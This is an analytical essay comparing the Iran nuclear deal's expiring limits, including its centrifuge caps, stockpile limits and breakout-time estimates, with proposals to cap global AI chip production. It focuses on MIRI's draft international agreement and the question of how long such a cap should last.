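# Sunset clauses in the Iran nuclear deal and how long a cap on AI chip fabrication should last

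## The Iran deal, chip factories and the question of duration

Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA) of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Most of the limits on uranium enrichment ran for fixed terms of eight to fifteen years. A sunset clause is a provision that ends a restriction on a set date unless someone acts to extend it. Critics of the deal said its sunset clauses would eventually allow the expansion the deal was supposed to prevent.

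People drafting proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence now face a similar choice. Some proposals would cap the number of AI chips that the world's factories may produce each year, and such a cap needs a clause on how long it lasts. The Iran deal is a natural precedent because it also limited machinery with both civilian and dangerous uses, and that machinery kept improving while the limits were in force.

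### Enrichment and breakout

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% U-235, while a weapon needs at least 90%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium to either level, which is why governments worry about who owns these machines.

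To enrich uranium in a centrifuge, operators turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a rotor that spins in a vacuum at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. Molecules containing U-238 are about one percent heavier than those containing U-235 and drift towards the wall. The gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in U-235, and the operators draw it off and pass it to the next centrifuge. A single pass achieves very little, so plants connect many centrifuges in chains called cascades.

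The separative work unit, or SWU, measures how much of this sorting a centrifuge or a plant does. Its formal definition compares what comes out with what went in:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, leftover "tails" and feed, and p, t and f are the shares of U-235 in each. Producing a kilogram of uranium at 5% takes 7.9 SWU if the tails contain 0.25% U-235. On the same assumption, a kilogram at 90% takes about 208 SWU. Nearly four-fifths of that work is done by the time the uranium reaches 5%, so a stock of reactor-grade uranium has already had most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The later steps take little work because so little material remains. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade metal.

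Centrifuges differ widely in output. The IR-1, Iran's first model, produces 0.5 to 1.0 separative work units (SWU) a year in production, while the later IR-6 produces roughly 5.25, by the estimate in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges*. An Iranian spokesman claimed 20 SWU for the IR-8 in the Financial Tribune's *IR-8 to Up Enrichment Capacity 20-Fold*, but that figure is not a measurement. A limit on the number of centrifuges therefore does little to limit enrichment capacity unless it also specifies the model.

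Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Section 3: Understanding the JCPOA* puts that amount at roughly 25 kilograms, which takes about 5,200 separative work units (SWU) to produce from natural uranium. The JCPOA left Iran with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium. At about 0.8 SWU each per year, the figure in Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, they would produce some 4,000 SWU a year and need about fifteen months, or less if they started with uranium already enriched. This fits the usual estimate of at least a year, up from two to three months before the deal. These figures exclude the time needed to turn the material into a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* notes that the one-year figure follows from the deal's limits and is not itself an obligation.

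### The bargain of 2015

Iran reached the agreement in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's foreign policy chief. Calling them signatories is slightly loose, because the plan is worded more like a political commitment than a treaty. The participants "have decided upon" it, and Iran's steps under it are "voluntary measures", although the plan also provided for a UN Security Council resolution to endorse it.

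Iran gave up a large part of its enrichment capacity. In July 2015 it had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium. It agreed to run 5,060 IR-1s at its Natanz plant and to store the surplus under the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Another 1,044 stayed at a second site, Fordow, where Iran was not allowed to use them on uranium. Iran also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium, about a quarter of the amount needed for one weapon after further enrichment.

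The deal also covered plutonium, the second route to a bomb. A reactor under construction at Arak would have made enough plutonium for about two weapons a year. Iran agreed to fill the reactor's core with cement, rebuild it to a design that makes very little plutonium, and ship the spent fuel abroad. It also accepted much closer inspection, from the uranium mills to the workshops that make centrifuge parts.

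In return, the Security Council would end the sanctions it had imposed since 2006, and the EU and the United States would lift or stop applying their own nuclear-related sanctions on oil, banking, insurance, shipping and gold. The main relief would come when the IAEA verified that Iran had done its part. Iran also gained the other powers' acceptance that it would keep enriching uranium. The preamble to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* describes an expected "gradual evolution" towards a commercial programme, which the other powers would treat like that of any other state without nuclear weapons.

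The deal is no longer in operation. Iran declared it over in October 2025, and in March 2026 the United States and Israel began a military campaign that struck some of Iran's nuclear sites (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Power in Iran*).

### Making an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Production starts in a fab, a factory that builds circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. The fab needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. Logic chips do the calculating, and each new generation of the technology for making them, called a process node, yields more computing per wafer. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which holds data close to the processor so that the processor doesn't have to wait for it. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into one unit, ready for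 testing and assembly into servers.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than a thousand process steps in chip fabrication, and up to 500 specialised chemicals for some circuits. Money alone is not enough to enter the industry, because a plant also needs a complete, qualified production line, service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

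So the industry has a few very narrow points. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list them:

- **Logic:** the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.
- **Packaging:** TSMC also dominates the method used for leading AI chips, and no rival works at comparable scale or yield.
- **Memory:** three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory.
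- **Equipment:** the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines.

Japan leads in the ultra-pure materials that the fabs consume, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The finished chips are less concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them.

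An AI chip is more like one of Iran's centrifuges than like its uranium. Both are machines that run for years, and newer models of each do more work. A fab is like the workshop that builds the centrifuges.

### A cap on chip production

A fab cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips, or how much computing capacity, the world's chip factories (fabs) may produce in a year. The fullest draft of one comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley whose staff regard smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the text of a model agreement with commentary on each article.

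Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training AI models above a set amount of computation. Members would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared facilities so that the ban could be verified. The threshold is the capacity of sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit of computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

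Article VI controls chip production mainly through monitoring. Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared facility, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The cap comes in the article's last paragraph, which lets an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits should leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest growth in approved uses, but not for stockpiling.

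Stockpiles are a worry because they could shorten breakout time, which for AI is the time from leaving an agreement to building the prohibited system. Monitoring works only while a country lets inspectors in. Once it expels them, its breakout time depends on how many chips it already has, and a production limit keeps that number down in advance. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft leaves breakout time shorter than it might be. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them. They let production continue because they think the chips are useful and that inspectors can keep track of them.

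The word "may" in that paragraph means that the Council can set a cap but does not have to. Under the draft, production is unlimited by default, though closely watched. Article VI gives no figure for a cap, and the Council acts only by consensus, so either government could keep one from ever coming into force.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but each transfer of manufacturing equipment would need the Council's consensus, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues make this distinction because a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a fab can produce chips for many years. They are most concerned about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain as a member in good standing, and then withdraws.

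This is a good argument, and it exposes a weakness in the cap. The limit in Article VI is meant to prevent excess production capacity, but it applies to output. A fab could comply by running at half speed, then double production the week after the cap ended. Some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used for smartphone chips, and the draft doesn't restrict trade between members in non-AI chipmaking equipment. It helps that owners have little reason to build fabs they may not use, and memory and packaging would still delay a sudden switch to AI chips. But the approval rule for equipment probably does more than the cap to restrain capacity.

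An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), describes a harsher "Chip Production Moratorium", in effect a cap of zero on new AI computing hardware. Rival states can confirm that a fab is closed from satellite images and electricity use, which is much easier than counting chips at a working one. The researchers think a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades if governments act soon enough.

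Few proposed agreements include a cap on chip production. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026, only MIRI's draft and one other from 2025 have one. When Barnett restated the MIRI plan in August 2026, he listed close tracking of chip production among its key elements, but not a ceiling on output.

No government has adopted a fab cap, but governments do restrict where chips go. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the 2022 and 2023 US controls on exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reports that by March 2026 US officials had drafted rules that would require a permit for almost any export of AI chips. Under those rules, TSMC could still make as many chips as it could sell to approved buyers.

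### How high, and for how long

The level of a fab cap and its duration are separate decisions. Negotiators could agree on a strict cap for two years or a loose one for twenty, and a government might accept a low cap only because it ends early. The Iran deal also set the two separately, limiting Iran to 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. But level and duration affect each other when chips improve. If each new chip does more work than the one it replaces, a cap on the number of chips becomes looser every year and may stop restraining anyone well before it expires.

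Negotiators can set the duration of a cap in three main ways. They can choose an end date, after which the cap lapses unless the parties agree to extend it. They can keep the cap until someone demonstrates a stated result, such as a reliable way of checking that an advanced AI system will do what people intend. Or they can set no end and review the cap regularly, keeping it until the parties decide to change it. The Iran deal relied mostly on dates, while MIRI's proposed agreement is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

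## What the Iran deal limited, and when each limit was to end

The Iran deal's limits were to end in stages, from 2020 to 2041, and a few had no end date. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, publishes the two annexes that contain most of the timetable. *Annex I* lists the nuclear limits, and *Annex V* sets the order in which the two sides had to act. Other dates are in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, and in an enrichment plan that Iran gave the IAEA in confidence.

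### Two clocks

The nuclear limits were timed from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps, such as removing its surplus centrifuges. The UN's measures and a second round of EU and US sanctions relief were timed from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015.

Adoption Day came ninety days after the Security Council endorsed the deal, whatever Iran had done by then. Implementation Day came only once Iran had done the required work and inspectors had approved it. Iran worked quickly because the main sanctions relief would not start until Implementation Day, so the two ten-year periods began only three months apart. If Iran had needed two years to remove its centrifuges, its ten-year limits would have ended about two years later, but the UN's end date would still have been October 2025.

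The difference mattered because the resolution contained the deal's strongest means of enforcement, a procedure called snapback that let a single party restore UN sanctions. A party that believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal would notify the Security Council, which then had thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it passed nothing, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day. Russia or China could normally veto sanctions, but vetoing this resolution would only help to restore them.

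Snapback was to end with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025. From that day the old sanctions resolutions could no longer be restored, and the Council would take Iran's nuclear programme off its agenda. The cap on centrifuges would last another ninety days, and the caps on Iran's stockpile and enrichment level would last more than five years longer. If Iran broke the stockpile cap in 2028, the other powers could still ask the Council for sanctions, but they would need a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

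The same resolution required Council approval for most of Iran's nuclear-related imports. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) points out that this control would lapse after year 10, when Iran planned to expand its centrifuge programme. The Institute suggested that the Council extend the whole resolution for another ten years.

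The resolution did not commit the powers to extending snapback. It let the Joint Commission, the committee of all the deal's participants, review how long the UN's trade, arms and missile restrictions should last. But the Commission could recommend a change only by consensus, and Iran was a member. Any promise to prolong snapback would have been political, made outside the text, and the Council would still have had to pass a new resolution to fulfill it.

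### The schedule

The dates in this table come from the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* or follow from the terms in the annexes, the resolution and the enrichment plan. "AD" means the term ran from Adoption Day, and "ID" means it ran from Implementation Day.

| Limit | Term | End date | What became allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN controls on trade in conventional arms with Iran | 5 years (AD) | 18 October 2020 | Arms sales without the Council's approval |
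| UN missile restrictions; remaining EU proliferation sanctions | 8 years (AD) | 18 October 2023 | Missile-related trade without the Council's approval; the United States was to seek repeal of its nuclear sanctions laws |
| No manufacture of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges beyond those needed for testing | 8 years (ID) | 16 January 2024 | Up to 200 of each model a year, without rotors |
| IR-6 and IR-8 tests in groups of about 20 machines at most | 8.5 years (ID) | 16 July 2024 | Tests with up to 30 machines of each model |
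| Resolution 2231, including snapback and control of nuclear imports | 10 years (AD) | 18 October 2025 | UN sanctions could return only through a new resolution |
| 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years (ID) | 16 January 2026 | Enrichment with advanced centrifuges; manufacture of complete IR-6s and IR-8s |
| 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges | Years 11 to 13 (ID) | 16 January 2029 | Any number of these two models |
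| Enrichment to 3.67%; stockpile of 300 kg; enrichment at Natanz only; no reprocessing of spent fuel | 15 years (ID) | 16 January 2031 | Higher enrichment, larger stocks and new sites, under ordinary inspection |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years (ID) | 16 January 2036 | Manufacture without this extra monitoring |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years (ID) | 16 January 2041 | Mining and milling without this extra monitoring |
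| No work on designing a nuclear explosive; early notice of new facilities; export of the Arak reactor's spent fuel | No end date | None | Not applicable |

Some of the UN and EU steps could come earlier if the IAEA reached its Broader Conclusion, a finding that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use.

The largest group of limits was to end in year 15. Besides those in the table, Iran's promises not to produce uranium or plutonium metal, not to enrich uranium to 20% or more, and not to keep any nuclear material at Fordow would all have expired in January 2031. Iran also said that it "does not intend" to reprocess spent fuel (chemically separate the plutonium from it) after the fifteen years, but this statement of intention bound Iran less than its promise not to reprocess during them.

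Monitoring was to last longer than the limits. For twenty years Iran had to give inspectors an inventory of its rotor tubes and bellows, the parts that spin inside a centrifuge, and let them monitor the machines that make these parts. Between 2031 and 2036 the IAEA would therefore have known how many centrifuges Iran was building, although the deal no longer restricted the number. The 25-year monitoring of ore was meant to make secret enrichment harder. As the Arms Control Association explains in its analysis of the deal, a secret enrichment plant needs a secret supply of uranium, which is hard to obtain if inspectors account for everything that leaves the mills.

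Several duties had no expiry date. Iran could never run computer models of nuclear explosive devices or develop explosively driven neutron sources, which can start a bomb's chain reaction. It needed the Joint Commission's approval for certain detonators and high-speed cameras that also have civilian uses. Iran had to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one, while its basic inspection agreement remained in force. For the Arak reactor's lifetime, Iran had to send the reactor's spent fuel abroad.

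The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access at short notice, would also be permanent once Iran ratified it. Iran applied it provisionally from Implementation Day and had to "seek" ratification by October 2023. The government could not promise ratification because parliament had to vote on it.

The bans on weapons work would have outlasted all the caps, so the common description of the deal as a fifteen-year agreement is only partly right. But these bans covered what Iran might do with weapons-grade uranium and did not restrict its ability to produce it.

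### Preparing for expansion, years 1 to 10

Iran continued to develop better centrifuges throughout the first ten years. Annex I allowed it to test four advanced models with uranium: the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8. Under the enrichment plan, Iran would spend a year on mechanical tests of the IR-8, then feed uranium to one machine, then to three, then to groups of about ten and about twenty, with roughly equal time for each.

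Iran had to run these tests without accumulating enriched uranium. Welded pipes behind the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades mixed the enriched and depleted gas back together. Engineers still learned how the machines performed, because they could measure how much each one had separated before the streams met.

The deal limited Iran's research on uranium enrichment. During the first ten years, Iran needed the Joint Commission's approval to build a prototype of any new centrifuge model, although it could design one on a computer without approval. It could test only the models named in the deal, and it could not use lasers or any other method besides centrifuges to separate uranium isotopes.

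The restrictions on manufacturing began to loosen in January 2024, when Iran could start making up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, but without rotors, so they could not enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security thought this step would let Iran open and test its factories before it needed them for much larger production. From January 2026 Iran could make the same numbers with rotors.

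### The confidential plan for years 11 to 13

Annex I capped Iran at 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years but set no number for the period after that. Instead, it required Iran to follow its own long-term enrichment plan, which the other powers had negotiated and approved but did not publish. In July 2016 the Associated Press obtained the plan from a diplomat, and a second diplomat who had a copy confirmed it was genuine. The AP reported, in a story CBS News published as *AP: Confidential document eases Iran nuke constraints*, that Iran could replace its IR-1s with thousands of advanced machines years before the deal's main limits expired.

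A State Department spokesman replied that there was no "secret document or secret deal". US officials said members of Congress had been able to read the plan, and its existence was public because Annex I mentions it. But the public could not see the numbers, and supporters of the deal had been describing them wrongly.

The Arms Control Association wrote in 2015 that Iran's enrichment capacity would stay constant for thirteen years, and that Iran would have to remove seven IR-1 centrifuges for every IR-6 it started if an IR-6 did seven times the work. The Association's summary of the deal, last reviewed in February 2025, still describes an exchange at equal capacity.

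The text of the plan does not support this. According to sections reproduced by the Institute for Science and International Security, which saw a copy, Iran would start year 11 with the capacity of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. It would expand that capacity "at a roughly linear rate" by installing 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges by the end of year 13, retiring the IR-1s as it installed the better machines.

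A footnote in the plan set the exact number of new machines. If an IR-4 produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could install 3,500 of them. If it produced 5 SWU or more, Iran could install 2,500. Between those values the number fell as the output rose, so the total stayed almost the same:

3,500 × 3.6 = 12,600 SWU a year

2,500 × 5 = 12,500 SWU a year

The IAEA would measure the machines' performance, and Iran would adjust their number every eight months if the results changed. This limited enrichment capacity, which is a better measure than a count of machines, but the limit did not hold once a machine's output exceeded 5 SWU a year. If Iran improved the IR-4 to 6 SWU, it could still install 2,500 and reach 15,000 SWU a year. The Institute noted that this gave Iran a reason to make its rotors spin faster, and found nothing in the deal that stopped it from trying.

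The plan also let Iran test one full cascade of each of the two most advanced models, with up to 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s. The plan ended with year 13. US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, who had helped to negotiate the deal, told the Associated Press that Iran could then install any number of advanced centrifuges (Jahn 2016, *AP Exclusive*). He was right about the IR-2m and IR-4, but Annex I's limit of 200 a year for the IR-6 and IR-8 seems to have continued to year 15.

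The plan's legal standing was also weak. Iran called it a voluntary commitment. The Institute worried that Iran might speed up the plan on its own, and could not tell what the deal would allow the other powers to do in response.

Sources date the plan's years differently. The Associated Press said that Iran could start replacing centrifuges in January 2027, and the Institute for Science and International Security's 2016 report also put year 11 in 2027. But if year 1 began on 16 January 2016, year 11 began on 16 January 2026, which is also when the ten-year cap in Annex I ended. The Institute's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* later placed the build-up in 2025 to 2028. Negotiators could have avoided this confusion by writing calendar dates into the plan.

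### Breakout time under the cap and after it

An enrichment hall can produce much more without getting larger if it uses more productive centrifuges. The table below compares models by assuming that each in turn fills all 5,060 places the deal allowed at Natanz. The last column shows how long the hall would take to do the 5,200 SWU needed for one bomb, starting from natural uranium. The outputs per machine are the Institute's 2016 estimates for centrifuges working in full cascades.

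| Centrifuge | SWU a year per machine | SWU a year from 5,060 machines | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 4,550 to 5,060 | 12 to 14 months |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | 18,700 | 3.3 months |
| IR-4 | 3.8 | 19,200 | 3.2 months |
| IR-6 | 6.5 | 32,900 | 1.9 months |
| IR-8 | 13 | 65,800 | 0.9 months |

The figures for the IR-2m and IR-4 are the most reliable, because Iran had run both in production-size cascades. The IR-6 had worked only in small groups, and the Institute's later estimate of 5.25 SWU would lengthen its time to 2.3 months. The IR-8 had not yet enriched any uranium. Its figure is 80% of a theoretical maximum, the share the other models usually achieve.

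Iran planned to fill only some of the 5,060 places with advanced machines by year 13. Under its plan, the IR-2ms and IR-4s would reach about 12,500 SWU a year by January 2029. The test cascades would add 975 SWU from the IR-6s and 1,092 from the IR-8s, bringing the total to 14,567, about three times the capacity under the cap. The Institute therefore divided the official breakout time of twelve months by three and estimated four months at the end of year 13. It warned that this simple scaling may understate the breakout time. In August 2015, before it saw the plan, it had estimated six months.

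The Associated Press calculated that breakout time would fall to six months or less. The State Department objected that it would fall gradually and would not halve to six months by year 11. Moniz said the promise of a one-year minimum had covered only the first ten years, according to the AP report as given in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*.

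The State Department was right about year 11, and the Associated Press was right about the plan's eventual effect. If capacity grew in a straight line, it would reach about 7,500 SWU a year at the end of year 11 and 10,000 at the end of year 12. By the Institute's method, breakout time would fall to about eight months, then six, and then four by the end of year 13. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) quotes the department's description of the change as "measured, incremental growth", but a tripling in three years is gradual only compared with a sudden jump.

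US officials also pointed out that the cap on Iran's stockpile would last until year 15. The formula for separative work shows how much the cap helped. The permitted 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. If the tails are left at 0.7% U-235, about the level of natural uranium, enriching this stock would yield 6.7 kilograms of weapons-grade material for some 360 SWU. To reach 25 kilograms, Iran would have to make the other 18.3 from natural uranium, which would take about 3,800 SWU. The total is roughly 4,150 SWU, about a fifth less than if Iran started with only natural uranium.

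Once the stockpile cap ended, Iran could keep as much reactor-grade uranium as it liked. About 1,100 kilograms of it, in the form of hexafluoride, would be enough to make the weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Starting from that material would reduce the remaining enrichment work to about 1,300 separative work units (SWU), which would take about a month with the capacity planned for the end of year 13.

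The two expiries would therefore have had effects of similar size. The growth in years 11 to 13 would have roughly tripled Iran's enrichment capacity, and the end of the stockpile cap in year 15 would have cut the remaining work by about two-thirds. These effects multiply, and the number of centrifuges reflects only half of what the end of the deal would have changed.

In a radio interview in April 2015, before the negotiators finished the text, Barack Obama acknowledged that a "more relevant fear" than hidden stocks was that Iran would have fast centrifuges in years 13 to 15. By then, he said, breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, 2015).

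He said this while defending the deal. Breakout time was then only two to three months, and he argued that having more than a year's warning for over a decade would be very valuable. He also argued that a later president would have the same military options and know more about Iran's programme. But he was inconsistent about how long this warning would last. He spoke of having at least a year's warning for "13, 14, 15 years", then said that the warning might be much shorter in years 13 and 14.

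At the end of year 13, Iran would still have needed months to produce material for a bomb under the plan, so "almost down to zero" is an exaggeration for that date. It fits the period after year 15 much better. The Institute reported that after year 13, Iran wanted to build up quickly to 100,000 SWU a year. A plant of that size could produce material for a bomb in about five days with enough reactor-grade uranium, or in about nineteen days if it started with natural uranium.

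### Machines developed while the cap was in force

Iran could have reached the capacity planned for year 13 without any new technology. It had more than 13,000 surplus centrifuges in storage, most of them IR-1s, which alone would have supplied much of the increase. Even in the first ten years, the one-year breakout time depended on these centrifuges staying in storage. The Institute calculated that breakout time would drop to seven months if Iran put its roughly 1,000 stored IR-2ms back into use.

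The longer-term goal of 100,000 SWU a year would have required more than 100,000 IR-1s, a model that the Arms Control Association describes as inefficient and prone to crashing. It would have required only about 15,400 IR-6s, or 7,700 IR-8s if these performed as the Institute estimated. Without the newer models, expanding that much would have been slow, expensive and hard to keep running. How much Iran could expand after the cap ended therefore depended on the research it did while the cap was in force.

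Iran could also have added enrichment capacity by manufacturing centrifuges while the cap was in force. If it had made IR-6s and IR-8s at the maximum permitted rate from the start of year 9 to the end of year 15, and later added rotors to those made in the first two years, it could have had 1,400 of each by January 2031. By the Institute's estimates, these would be capable of about 27,300 SWU a year, more than five times the capacity of the original 5,060 IR-1s. This is an upper limit, because Annex I tied production to Iran's stated needs. Potential that builds up under a restriction and comes into use when the restriction ends is called an overhang, and the deal's timetable allowed one.

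The negotiators probably expected the research to go slowly. Moniz told a Senate committee in July 2015 that Iran was unlikely to have advanced centrifuges ready for deployment in ten years. The IR-4 had not worked well. Its bellows, a flexible joint in the rotor, were made of carbon fibre, which is more likely to crack than the steel in the IR-2m. The Institute also thought Iran might decide that its plan made no economic sense and buy enriched uranium abroad.

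Iran overcame many of these difficulties after it had stopped observing the deal's limits. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) counted 39 cascades of IR-2ms and 18 of IR-4s installed at Natanz. Iran's total installed capacity was about 58,800 SWU a year, four times what it had planned for January 2029. Iran had also told the IAEA that it intended to connect 1,152 IR-6s in a single cascade.

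## Whether the expiry dates legitimised later expansion

Opponents of the Iran deal objected to its end dates even if Iran obeyed every limit. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015, during the talks, that Iran might break the deal. He thought it more dangerous that Iran could "get to the bomb by keeping the deal", because nearly all the restrictions would end in about a decade. He said Iran could then build enough centrifuges to fuel an arsenal within weeks, "with full international legitimacy" (The Iran Primer, *Netanyahu Speech*).

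Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, both former US secretaries of state, made a related argument in the Wall Street Journal the next month. They wrote that talks begun twelve years earlier to deny Iran the capability to build a nuclear arsenal were ending with an agreement that "concedes this very capability", a passage quoted by the Jewish Ledger. Over those years, Iran had gone from about 100 centrifuges to almost 20,000, according to their figures as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-secretaries of state Kissinger, Shultz pan Obama's Iran nuclear deal*.

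The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank opposed to the deal, argued in testimony to a House subcommittee that Iran "does not need to cheat" because it could wait for the main constraints to lapse and then have an industrial-size enrichment programme and almost no breakout time (FDD, 2017). *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a March 2018 leaflet from the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC, claimed that the deal had "legitimized Iran's nuclear program".

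Two months later Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), he called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" and said that Iran could soon be on the verge of breakout even if it fully complied. That was wrong for 2018, when the cap on centrifuges had more than seven years to run, but reasonable for the early 2030s. Some supporters of the deal were also uneasy about the expiry dates. Goldenberg, of the Center for a New American Security, called the lifting of limits after 10 to 15 years perhaps the deal's greatest weakness.

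The claim that the end dates "legitimised" Iran's later expansion can mean several things. One is that they gave Iran a legal right it had lacked, which is mostly wrong. Another is that they committed other governments to accepting an industrial-scale programme, which is mostly right. FDD claims that they gave Iran a reason to wait and prepare instead of cheating. Whether that is true depends on what Iran would have done in years when the deal was no longer working.

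### The law before and after the limits

From 2006 the UN Security Council required Iran to stop all uranium enrichment. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, the Council's six resolutions reinforced an earlier IAEA call for Iran to suspend all its work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water. Iran ignored the resolutions and kept adding centrifuges.

Under paragraph 18 of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the Security Council would cancel its resolutions demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium once the IAEA had verified Iran's first steps, which happened in January 2016. Iran therefore regained its legal freedom to enrich when the deal began, ten years before the cap on centrifuges was due to end. The change was to become final in October 2025, when the snapback mechanism, which could restore the demand, was due to expire.

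Once the caps ended, Iran's main legal obligations would come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept IAEA inspection (Article III). The treaty does not limit centrifuges, enrichment levels or stockpiles. A speaker in a July 2015 discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2015), a Washington research institute, said the treaty offered no basis for any limit except the ban on making a nuclear weapon, and did not define what counts as one. Chin and Lincy (2017) point out in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* that after fifteen years Iran could enrich uranium even to weapons grade.

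The law that would apply to Iran after 2031 was very permissive, but it had been so since long before the deal. Iran would have had slightly stricter obligations than other NPT members, because the deal's bans on weapons design work had no end date. Netanyahu's claim that Iran could reach the bomb by keeping the deal is inaccurate, because building one would have broken both the deal and Article II of the NPT. Iran could, however, lawfully have acquired all the material it needed to build one.

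Critics can answer that without the deal the Council's demand would have stayed in force indefinitely. The Carnegie speaker replied that none of the resolutions mentioned permanent restrictions, and that the Council wanted Iran to take steps to build confidence in its intentions. Richard Nephew, a former US official who took part in the talks, similarly told a Senate committee that even the earliest resolutions described a package in which sanctions would end once Iran had satisfied the IAEA and the six powers (Nephew, 2015, *Written Testimony of Richard Nephew*).

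That answer is only partly convincing. Relief under the old resolutions depended on Iran satisfying the inspectors and the other governments, whereas the deal's limits ended on set dates whether or not anyone was satisfied. The negotiators had a suitable test in the IAEA's Broader Conclusion, but they used it only to bring dates forward. The second round of sanctions relief would come after eight years or when the IAEA reached its conclusion, "whichever is earlier", so it would come after eight years even if the IAEA never reached that conclusion.

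### The dispute over a right to enrich

Iran's leaders believed their country had a right to enrich uranium with or without the deal. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and they argued that this made limits and sanctions an infringement of Iran's sovereign rights. On that reading, Iran agreed in 2015 to restrain itself for a time, and the end dates gave it no new right. The deal describes Iran's steps as "voluntary measures", which fits this view.

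US and other Western officials read the treaty differently. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, they argued that the NPT does not specifically grant a right to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and that any rights it does grant come with the duties in Articles II and III. Some critics added that a state that had illicitly researched nuclear weapons had an especially weak claim to enrichment.

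The two readings differ mainly over what other countries may do about Iran's enrichment. Under both, the treaty doesn't forbid enrichment under inspection, and non-nuclear-weapon states such as Japan, Germany and Brazil enrich uranium. If enrichment is a right, other governments wrong Iran when they obstruct it. If the treaty merely leaves it unregulated, they can refuse to sell equipment, impose sanctions, or ask the Security Council to order a halt, as it did in 2006.

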